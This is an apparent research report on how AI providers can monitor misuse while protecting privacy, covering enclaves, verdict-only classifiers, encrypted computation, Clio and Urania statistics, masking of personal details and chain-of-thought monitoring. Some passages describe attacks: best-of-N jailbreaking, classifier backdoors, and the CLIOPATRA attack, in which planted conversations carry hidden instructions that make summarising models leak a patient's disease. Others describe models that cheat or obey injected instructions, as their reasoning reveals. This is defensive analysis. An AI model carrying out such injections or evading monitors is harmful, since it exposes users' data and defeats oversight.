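| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, and since 2026 also Nvidia and Intel chips in Google's cloud | All the software, in compiled form | No account of detection in the 2026 announcement |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia H100 AI chips | Compiled software, but not models or system prompts | Safety classifiers run inside, and Meta cannot learn their results |
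| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Fingerprints of the software and a summary of an outside audit | No account of detection in the technical paper |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. According to VentureBeat's summary, the system's requirements forbid keeping personal data and rule out special access for staff, even during an incident. In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

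Google also excludes emergency access. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a separate server that limits how often each device can use the system and issues anonymous tokens, so requests never carry the user's identity. The paper's protections against misuse are meant to stop employees and intruders from reaching users' data. The accompanying announcement, *Private AI Compute*, presents the privacy protections as an addition to "our existing AI safeguards", but the paper does not explain how those safeguards work on text that Google cannot see.

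Meta has published the most. Its white paper lists safety models, a database and a set of thresholds among the files it loads into the enclaves. The system also hides the size of the traffic to its classifiers, because a change in size might reveal a classifier's result. The white paper uses "abuse detection" to mean detecting tampering with Meta's machines.

In May 2026, Meta began using Private Processing for a chatbot mode called Incognito Chat. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta promises that nobody at the company can read these conversations. According to *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026), Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot would steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting" with them. The mode handles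 only text, and users must confirm their age.

These safeguards can stop a harmful answer, but no one at Meta learns that a user asked for one. They are also weak against repeated attempts. The enclave receives only the conversation that the phone sends, so it has no record of earlier attempts when a user opens a new chat. Suspending an account after several blocked attempts would hamper best-of-N jailbreaking, but Meta cannot see which attempts the enclave has blocked. Meta can still limit the total number of requests, because each credential works only a fixed number of times.

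Enclaves are now also reaching business customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company was piloting a system called Private Inference with a small group of customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

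### Classifiers that release only a verdict

A provider that sells powerful models to businesses may need to suspend a customer who is planning an attack. An enclave could let the provider do this without seeing the conversation. A classifier inside the enclave would read the decrypted text and score it for categories such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a score exceeded a threshold, the software would release a short, fixed-format message giving the account, category and severity. A filter in the attested code would block everything else.

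Meta already filters its technical logs this way. Only log messages that match an approved list can leave the enclave, and the list is part of the software the processor measures. Tetali argued in the 2026 USENIX Security talk that such infrastructure can support strong guardrails without making human access routine, and called this an open area of exploration.

The enclave could also link conversations by keeping a running suspicion score for each user. It could encrypt the score with a key available only to approved software, and send an alert once the score passed a threshold. Storing the score would break the promise Apple, Meta and Google make to keep nothing between sessions, so this method suits business accounts better than a service like Incognito Chat.

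#### Updates and secret classifiers

Developers have to keep updating classifiers because attackers keep finding ways around them, and every update changes the software that users are trusting. Under Meta's system, a phone accepts a new model once Cloudflare has logged its fingerprint. The log makes a secret change easier to discover, but nobody outside Meta has to approve the change first. If an update contains a security fix that Meta received in confidence, researchers may have to wait about 90 days to examine it. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026 and found 30 still in their initial state, with no history of updates for outsiders to study.

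Developers also want to keep classifiers secret, because an attacker with a copy could test requests against it until one got through. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, addresses a similar problem with the weights of the main model. The enclave runs a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud company and the customer can all audit its source code. Several parties can compile the code independently and check that they get the same program. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the enclave has proved which program it is running.

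The paper does not discuss misuse monitoring, but a developer could load a secret safety classifier in the same way. Customers could then confirm from the public program that the classifier can release only a verdict, without seeing how it reaches one. The provider could publish changes to the program well in advance and update the classifier more often.

Thresholds need the same protection as the program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure critical data and never to trust data that the enclave has not measured. A machine's operator who could supply an unmeasured threshold could make the classifier flag nearly every conversation without changing the attested code. Meta logs its thresholds in their own section, but its list of the file types researchers can examine does not mention them.

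An independent auditor could test a secret classifier and publish the results with the classifier's fingerprint, so that customers would know which version was tested. If the auditor ran 3,000 typical legal conversations through the classifier and none were flagged, the auditor could be 95% confident that it flags fewer than one such conversation in 1,000. But this test could easily miss a backdoor that flags conversations containing one particular name.

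#### What a verdict reveals

If a classifier flags one request in 1,000, its verdict carries on average about 0.011 bits of information about a request, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A flag reveals much more than the absence of one because it places the request in a rare group that the provider has defined.

The greater danger is that a provider could choose what the classifier detects. A classifier built to detect talk of a merger at a law firm could reveal the secret with a single bit. With 32 possible messages, a verdict can carry up to five bits, and four such verdicts are enough to single out one item from about a million. So besides a limit on the length of verdicts, customers need a published list of categories, a limit on how many alerts the software can send, and some assurance that the classifier detects only what is on the list.

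*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, a 2024 paper by Mallory Knodel, Andrés Fábrega and colleagues, sets a stricter standard for messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. It recommends processing these messages on the user's device whenever possible. If they are processed elsewhere, no third party should be able to see them, and the system should use them only to fulfil that user's request. A classifier that makes the model refuse could arguably meet the condition on use, because it affects only the answer, but one that alerts the provider uses the message for another purpose. So even if an enclave keeps the text secret, the system can still use it in a way that violates what users expect from end-to-end encryption.

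### Speed, cost and hardware weaknesses

Enclaves on AI chips are fast enough for ordinary use. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, ran a model with 32 billion weights in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 (*Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the enclave added slightly less than 1% to the response time. The software was an unaudited research prototype. Phala's *Private Inference*, a vendor's product page, puts the overhead at 5% to 15%. Neither figure includes a safety classifier, which would take extra computation with or without an enclave.

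The hardware is less secure than the phrase "not even the provider" suggests. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory, or the links between chips when a model runs on several. Meta points out that tapping these links would be difficult, and says it is considering newer hardware that encrypts them. AMD does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers data from signs such as the use of shared memory.

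In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that taps a server's memory with equipment costing under $1,000. On Intel servers, they extracted the secret keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign a false report that makes a phone mistake an ordinary, readable machine for an enclave. On AMD servers, they extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside the enclave, but not the processor's attestation key. The attack requires physical access to a server, which the provider has but outsiders rarely do.

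Apple and Meta try to make a stolen key less useful. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in its system, and it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components. Meta logs which machines belong to its system, so a key from a processor elsewhere should not work. Anonymous routing also makes it hard to direct a particular person's messages to a compromised machine. These measures make an attack harder, but users still rely partly on the provider's physical security.

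Enclaves can also help safety by protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need the report's two highest security levels. In their design, the key service can log every decryption of the weights and stay offline when nobody needs the model.

#### Computing without decryption

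Homomorphic encryption does not require the user to trust the provider's hardware, because the server never decrypts the text. Suppose a user wants a server to double the number 3 without learning it. The user adds a secret 50 and sends 53, the server returns 106, and the user subtracts 100, twice the secret, to get 6. A language model also has to multiply hidden numbers by each other and apply more complicated functions, which this simple scheme cannot do. Practical homomorphic encryption schemes support these operations, but each one adds to a small error in the encrypted numbers, and the server must periodically run a slow procedure called bootstrapping to reduce it.

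THOR, a 2025 system by Moon and colleagues, took about ten minutes on one AI chip to process a short encrypted text with BERT-base. Without encryption, the same task takes a few thousandths of a second. BERT-base has only 110 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one pass through a model with 70 billion weights would take more than four days. A chatbot also needs a new pass for each token it writes, although later passes can reuse earlier work. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the overhead of cryptographic methods as still impractical for large language models.

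Even if it were fast, homomorphic encryption would hamper monitoring more than an enclave does. A server could run a safety classifier on the encrypted prompt and get an encrypted flag f, equal to 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise. It could then return

(1 − f) × answer

A user with a harmful request would decrypt only zeros, so the system could refuse without anyone at the provider learning of the request. But the provider could not read f, because only the user has the key. The provider could require users to share control of the key with an independent body, but that body and the provider could then together decrypt ordinary prompts.

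### Proof of what someone sent

Encrypted messaging services have long had to handle complaints about messages they cannot read. A recipient can forward an abusive message to the company, but the company needs to know that the recipient did not invent it. In 2016, Facebook introduced a method now known as message franking. Suppose Ben sends Carla a threat, m:

1. Ben's phone picks a random number r and computes t = H(r, m), where H is a cryptographic hash. It encrypts m and r for Carla and attaches t.
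2. Facebook cannot read m. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag over t, the names of the sender and recipient, and the time, and forwards everything to Carla.
3. Carla's phone decrypts m and r, and rejects the message if H(r, m) does not equal t.
4. If Carla reports the threat, her phone sends Facebook m, r, t and the tag. Facebook repeats both calculations, and if they match, Ben's account sent exactly that message.

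Carla cannot substitute other words, because she would have to find a different message that produces the same t. Facebook learns the contents of only the messages that someone reports. But Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed in 2018 that a flaw in Facebook's scheme for attachments let a sender send an abusive picture that the recipient could not report.

A user who wants an AI model's help with an attack has no reason to report the conversation. Verifiable reports are more useful when the model itself does harm, for example by encouraging a user to stop taking medicine. WhatsApp users can already export a record of their Private Processing requests and responses, with the attestation data. The fields that Meta lists do not include a signature on the response, which someone would need in order to prove to a regulator what the model wrote.

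The same technique could make appeals possible. When an enclave flags a conversation, it could attach t = H(r, conversation) to the verdict and send r to the user. A chemistry teacher whose account was suspended could then submit the conversation and r, and the provider could confirm that this was the text the classifier had flagged. An attacker could not substitute a harmless conversation. If the teacher didn't want anyone to read the text, a second enclave could run a more careful classifier on it and release only whether the appeal had succeeded. Users who had not kept their conversations could not appeal this way, and Incognito Chats disappear by default.

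### Scanning on the device

Some harm goes unreported because everyone in a conversation takes part in it. Client-side scanning addresses this by checking material on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Apple announced the best-known plan in August 2021. Before uploading a photograph to Apple's online storage, an iPhone would compare it with fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's reviewers could look at an account only after about 30 matches.

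A threshold like this greatly reduces false alarms. If one harmless photograph in a million matched by mistake, about 10% of people with 100,000 photographs would have at least one false match, but practically nobody would have 30, as long as errors were independent. Scanning can therefore find collections of known images while keeping nearly all other users' photographs private.

*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers, argues against it. Once every phone has a scanner, a government can demand that the company add political images to the list, and users cannot tell from the fingerprints which images it contains. Attackers can study the software on their own phones, learn to evade it, and try to incriminate others. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had produced different images with the same fingerprint, which undermines the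 assumption that errors are independent. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

A detector that warns the user about someone else's messages has much less potential for surveillance than one that reports the user to a company, even if both run on the same phone. The WhatsApp scam detector that Meta (2026) describes is of the first kind. It runs entirely on the phone, message content never leaves the device, and Meta receives only anonymous totals with differential privacy.

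The case for scanning on the device is weaker for cloud AI services than for messages between people. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so a classifier in the same enclave can check it, and the provider can keep that classifier secret from attackers. Scanning on the device makes more sense if the model also runs there.

### Self-hosted models

Running a model locally gives users the clearest assurance of privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that people control their own devices and researchers can inspect the hardware and software. A phone maker can still build safety checks into a model it supplies in its own app. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the user also controls the checks.

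The developer of an open-weight model can test the model before release, but afterwards the developer sees no accounts, usage volumes or prompts. It cannot suspend an attacker or force anyone to install a safer version. Users can also remove safeguards, including unlearning, with a little fine-tuning. If a user rents the hardware, the cloud company can still see the account and how much computation it uses, but this reveals little about what the computation is for.

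A company that hosts a model for its staff may still have better internal oversight than it would under zero data retention. A bank, for example, can log every prompt, link conversations over months and let its own investigators read them. But like other records that customers hold, these logs do not help if the company itself is the attacker, and nobody can compare them with the records of other victims.

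Critics of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule argued that it would push customers towards such models. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies were increasingly interested in "sovereign AI", which ranges from running open models in their own cloud accounts to owning the chips. An anonymous adviser, whose company works closely with Anthropic, described an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule among businesses. The founder of a voice AI company said control over data had become a frequent topic. The article gives no figures for how many customers moved.

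The same article also attributes the interest to news of AI agents breaking into computer systems and to executives' fear that AI companies would learn their trade secrets. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir encouraged that fear in July, though both have a commercial interest in the matter. But self-hosting requires more expertise, and the open models may be less capable. A company that objected only to retention could more easily use OpenAI's zero data retention, and since September eligible customers have also been able to use Anthropic's Fable models without retention.

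Even a modest shift could cancel the benefit of stricter monitoring. Suppose a provider detects 60% of serious attacks through business accounts under zero data retention, and 80% with 30-day logs. If a share m of those attacks moves to self-hosted models along with the customers, the provider detects more attacks under the stricter rule only while

(1 − m) × 80% > 60%

which means that m must be below 25%. These detection rates are invented, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published real ones. The calculation also ignores attacks that a company's own security staff would catch, and any reduction in harm from attackers having to use weaker models.

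Better evidence would come from comparing spending on self-hosted models before and after June 2026 at companies the retention rule affected and at similar companies it did not. If spending rose equally in both groups, the rule was probably not the main cause.

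## Usage statistics that protect individual users

A provider that stores readable conversations can limit most of its staff to usage statistics that software compiles from the text. An overseer can then study millions of conversations without reading any of them, but the steps that hide individuals also hide small groups of dangerous users.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

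1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic instructs it to leave out personal details.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard clustering method, k-means, groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
4. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
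5. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details.
6. A final model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

At 2024 prices, analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, the more relevant test for safety work, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think Claude's reluctance to engage with such material explains part of the drop and also made the test conversations worse.

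A privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the original texts contained details that could identify a person or a small group. After the first step, the figure was about 1.5%, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained such details. The judge was itself a Claude model, which had classified 98% of 1,237 trial examples correctly.

### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that would not be visible in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but investigators found a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned it. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play.

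For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results back to accounts. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a company can catch abusers using private statistics. The spam cluster was probably large enough to pass a minimum size, but Anthropic could not have identified whom to ban from a total with no link to accounts.

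Aggregate statistics are better suited to checking the monitors themselves. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning another Claude model judged them to be. The classifiers too often flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer can find and correct such faults without knowing who wrote the conversations.

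Mistakes in the statistics are harder to find when nobody can read the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design studies of about 250,000 conversations each, and gave them only the aggregated results. Anthropic reports that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch for this reason. If the model has to say what went wrong in each conversation and cannot answer "nothing", it reports a fault in every one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the resulting clusters overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong.

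### Extracting one user's secret

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, and an attacker can give them different ones. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested this on their own copy of the system in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). They mixed invented medical conversations into a public collection of chats and tried to learn each invented patient's disease, knowing only the patient's age, sex and one symptom.

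Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50. The attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the patient's known details and contain hidden instructions to name the disease in the cluster's description. The software publishes the cluster only if the patient's conversation joins them and brings the total to 50.

With Claude models running the system, the attack identified the disease of 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known details alone. A more cautious version, which guessed only when a published description matched the patient, named the disease for 17% of patients and was right every time. Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of patients in a sample of 1,000 conversations, but only 2% in a sample of 100,000.

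Annamalai and colleagues ran the final privacy check on 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. More than half got the top privacy score, often because an age, a sex or a common illness does not identify anyone on its own.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only after they have passed, and staff review the clusters before releasing them. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations.

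Random sampling is probably the best defence, because an attacker can't make a study include the victim's conversation. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attack on someone with a single relevant conversation would fail at least 99.9% of the time. Sampling gives less protection to users as a whole, since an attacker might target thousands of people at once, though nobody has tested an attack on that scale. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which would force attackers to plant more conversations but also hide more kinds of rare misuse from researchers.

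### Urania's formal guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built at Google. It uses differential privacy, so its protection does not depend on how a language model behaves. The system adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each, then drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

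The researchers ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on the same public conversations. The table shows how many of the non-private version's topics Urania also found, and how often a language model preferred Urania's description of a conversation. The total ε is the sum of the privacy budgets for clustering, counting, choosing keywords and building the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics also found by Urania | Urania's description preferred |
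|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

At ε = 8, which specialists would call a reasonable privacy guarantee, nearly three quarters of the topics were missing. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues could not determine which kinds of conversation had disappeared, the information an overseer would most want.

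The preference scores make Urania's descriptions look better than they are. When a language model graded the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Urania's descriptions were often vague and sometimes wrong. For example, Urania put a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because the keyword list had no suitable word. A vague or wrong description could hide a new form of misuse in the same way. The provider can add terms such as "nerve agent" to the list in advance without weakening privacy, because they do not come from users' data, but it has to anticipate which terms it will need.

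Liu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect one sensitive medical conversation among 99 others. They ran this test only at ε = 21, so it does not compare privacy levels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the outsider scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could shift either score by about 0.04, so the difference is too small to show that Urania was safer.

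Annamalai and colleagues' attack gives stronger evidence. When its cautious version guessed a disease from Urania's output at ε = 25, the guess was correct 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the guess was correct 58% to 100% of the time. The noise therefore protected people much better than such a large ε guarantees.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not all of a person's conversations. Google has since applied the method to real requests for image generation and editing, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

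### Private statistics from an enclave

Urania protects what the provider publishes, but the provider still holds the conversations. Google's later system also keeps the original text from the company's own staff. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process them. Inside an enclave, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category, such as a business meeting or a note to self. Google receives only the totals, with noise added at ε = 1.

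An analyst can change the question at any time, because the guarantee depends on the noise in the totals, not on the question. Lagzdin and Ramage say that even a question designed to single out one user would not expose them. They describe the guarantee as covering a user, but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) states that it covers a single upload from a device. Someone with ten uploads in the same statistics could therefore have a combined ε of 10. The paper also acknowledges that the timing of programs and the size of encrypted files may leak information.

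With this system, an overseer could ask how many transcripts discuss planning an attack and learn that the number had doubled. Nobody could then open those transcripts to find out whether the users were planning a crime or writing fiction. The company could still respond with changes that affect everyone, such as stricter safeguards in the app.

### Why rare misuse disappears from the totals

Suppose three users share a dangerous pattern, such as asking for help with the same step in making a pathogen. The provider adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the number of users in each cluster and publishes a cluster only if the result is above 20. If each user counts once, in one cluster, this noise gives ε = 1. The three users' cluster appears only if the noise is greater than 17:

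Pr[3 + noise > 20] = ½ · e^(−17) ≈ 0.00000002

The chance is about 2 in 100 million.

| Users in the cluster | Chance that it appears |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000002% |
| 10 | 0.002% |
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 99.7% |

The same noise hardly affects common harms. If the number of users running romance scams rises from 2,000 to 2,200, the noise changes the measured increase by only about 2. These statistics measure how widespread a harm is, not how severe it is, so they reveal a spammer with 500 accounts but miss one capable bioterrorist. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio, which sets a minimum cluster size instead of adding noise, is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse.

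Lowering the threshold helps only if the provider watches few categories. With a threshold of 2, the three users' cluster has an 82% chance of appearing, but each empty category also has a 7% chance. Among 4,000 categories with no users, about 270 would appear by mistake. If the provider watches only ten dangerous categories chosen in advance, it can expect fewer than one false appearance. It could then learn that a few people were probably asking about pathogens, but not who they were.

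### Masking names before review

When staff do need to read conversations, software can first remove the personal details. Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, replaces eight kinds of text with labels:

- names and usernames of private individuals
- home and other private addresses
- personal email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and network addresses that are private or identify someone
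- dates linked to a person, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- passwords and other credentials

OpenAI internally uses a version of Privacy Filter, its model for masking personal details. OpenAI reports that on a corrected version of a public benchmark, the model found 98.1% of the personal details, and 96.8% of what it masked was personal. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten personal details would have an 18% chance of keeping at least one unmasked. Results can be much worse on unfamiliar text. On one specialised test, a score combining missed details and wrongly masked text rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained the model on examples from that field.

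Masking could remove evidence of misuse. If a user asks when a woman leaves work and which route she takes home, a reviewer needs to know whether she is a film character or the user's former wife. Masked network addresses could also keep a monitor from noticing that two conversations concern the same target. OpenAI warns that excessive redaction can remove context needed for review and auditing.

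No published study appears to have measured whether masking makes misuse classifiers less accurate. The closest evidence comes from *Redakto* (2026), which tested classifiers on medical conversations after replacing personal details with descriptive labels, random characters or a generic mask. Scores were between 0.82 and 0.86 for all three. But the purpose of a medical conversation rarely depends on the patient's name, whereas a name may be crucial in a case of stalking.

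Masking personal details might even reduce false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's classifiers flagged CVs because CVs contain many of the personal details that also appear in attempts to track people. Researchers could test this directly by running the same classifiers, with and without masking, on conversations about stalking, fraud and stolen passwords, and on harmless conversations that contain similar details.

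Providers can use consistent pseudonyms to keep some of the information that removing names would lose. If software replaces a name with "Person 17" wherever it appears, a reviewer can follow that person through several conversations without learning who they are. The table linking pseudonyms to names needs strict protection.

### Opening single cases

A provider can use statistics to find a problem, then follow a limited procedure that lets someone read the relevant conversations. Anthropic already works roughly this way. When a research study reveals signs of misuse, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety team. In the abuse cases it found using Clio, a few designated employees read conversations in a secure environment before the company banned any accounts.

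A stricter version could work as follows:

1. A private total rises above a level that the provider set in advance.
2. An investigator requests access, stating the reason, the category, the dates and the maximum number of conversations.
3. Someone outside the investigation approves or refuses the request.
4. Software selects conversations at random and masks personal details.
5. The investigator reads them, and a tamper-proof log records each one.
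6. If an account seems dangerous, the investigator asks separately to see the user's identity and other conversations.

A small sample is often enough to decide whether a cluster deserves attention. If an investigator reads 60 random conversations from a cluster of 5,000 and finds nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the cluster is harmful. They can also use the sample to check whether the software described the cluster correctly.

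This procedure works only if someone has kept the conversations, so it cannot be used for services with zero data retention unless the customer holds the records. A usage total also cannot trigger it when only three people are involved. The investigator therefore needs a separate way to receive reports from victims and alerts from classifiers that check each conversation.

Investigators should not authorise their own access, because people under pressure to find abuse tend to see reasons to read more. The provider's privacy officer could approve access to a small masked sample, if the officer is not responsible for enforcement targets. Revealing a user's identity is a greater intrusion and should require a second approval. If a conversation suggests an imminent attack, a senior member of the safety team could open it at once and justify the decision to the privacy officer afterwards.

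An outside body should inspect the log regularly, because the privacy officer also works for the company. The outside body could check how many requests the officer refused and how often the conversations turned out to be harmless. If police want the records, a court should decide whether they get them.

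## Personal data in the reasoning that monitors read

Besides prompts and responses, monitors can read the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. This reasoning may show what an agent plans to do before it acts, but it also often repeats personal details from the user's files and messages. A developer that wants to protect those details therefore has a reason to change or hide the text its monitors rely on.

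*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or examine the case more closely. Models that cheat on a task or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page often say so in their reasoning. The paper gives two reasons for this. On hard tasks, a model has to write down intermediate results because it has no other way to carry a long chain of steps forward. On easier tasks, models do not need to write out their reasoning but tend to do so anyway, which is less dependable.

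### How often personal details appear

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models as personal assistants. The main test used 20 invented people, each with 26 personal details such as age and health conditions. The model had to decide whether to share a particular detail in situations such as booking a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment. The researchers told the models to use placeholders for personal details in their reasoning.

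The eight reasoning models in the test largely did not follow this instruction. The share of their reasoning texts that contained at least one real detail ranged from 19% to 78%, and was about half for six of the eight. Most leaks were simple recall. For example, when asked for the user's age, a model wrote the age in its reasoning before deciding whether to share it.

The researchers then made three models reason for longer, raising the limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The models became more cautious, and the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points. But the share of reasoning texts containing personal details rose by about 12 points. Two of the models also gave fewer of the details they should have given.

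In another experiment, software replaced the personal details in the finished reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. This reduced the share of appropriate details that the models provided by 8 points on average and improved the privacy of their answers by only 3 points. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 took the details from the original prompt anyway, so the placeholders did not make their answers more private.

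Reasoning can reach people who were not meant to see it. In the same study, models accidentally continued their reasoning in the answer about 5.5% of the time. A simple malicious instruction could also make them repeat their reasoning, and in about a quarter of cases this revealed details that a similar attack on the prompt did not.

Each question in the main test was about a particular detail, which makes the model more likely to write that detail down. Newer evidence suggests this is only part of the explanation. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented records of several people and told them to disclose only the logged-in user's data. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies revealed protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated protected records in up to 32% of replies to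 questions unrelated to personal data. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

Commercial models have a similar weakness. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leakage rate from 52% to 86%. The prompt also required a written list of steps, which may explain part of the increase.

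Readable reasoning can also help overseers protect privacy. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether a person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had a diagnosis but only 25% of those who did not, so a refusal suggested that the person had one. The reasoning showed that this happened because the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse.

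### Training models to leave details out

In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on 350 examples of reasoning without personal details. In four of the models, personal data made up 3% to 12% of the reasoning text before training and at most 1.5% afterward. The reported fall for the fifth, QwQ-32B, is larger than its starting rate, so that figure must be wrong. Usefulness, which another language model scored out of 100, fell by at most 3.3 points. But every model scored above 97 before training, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a larger loss.

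Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, tried a more general approach. They trained models to follow instructions about the format, style or method of their reasoning, using 1,000 school maths problems that contained no instructions about privacy. Each model used one set of additional weights while reasoning and another while answering. In one test, each model had to reveal a secret only to users who gave the right password, without writing either in its reasoning. A privacy score of 100 means the reasoning contained no leaks.

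| Model | Reasoning privacy before | After | Maths accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26 | 22 | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14 | 45 | 41% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13 | 79 | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12 | 90 | 45% | 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 12 | 54 | 35% | 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 75 | 92 | 41% | 26% |

In every model except the smallest, the training made reasoning much more private but lowered maths accuracy by 13 to 19 points. Leaving out personal details cannot have caused this loss directly, because solving a maths problem does not depend on them. Puerto and colleagues attribute the loss partly to their small training set and partly to a known trade-off between following instructions and reasoning well. On the password task, four of the six models became slightly or clearly better at giving the secret to the right users.

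*SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes little compute and no retraining, but leaves most leaks in place. It compares a model's activations on examples with and without leaks, then uses the difference to push the activations away from the leaky pattern as the model begins to respond. This reduced the share of QwQ-32B's reasoning texts with leaks from 73% to 60%, with no loss of usefulness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 39% to 32%, and the model's usefulness score fell by about 6%.

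### What privacy training might hide from monitors

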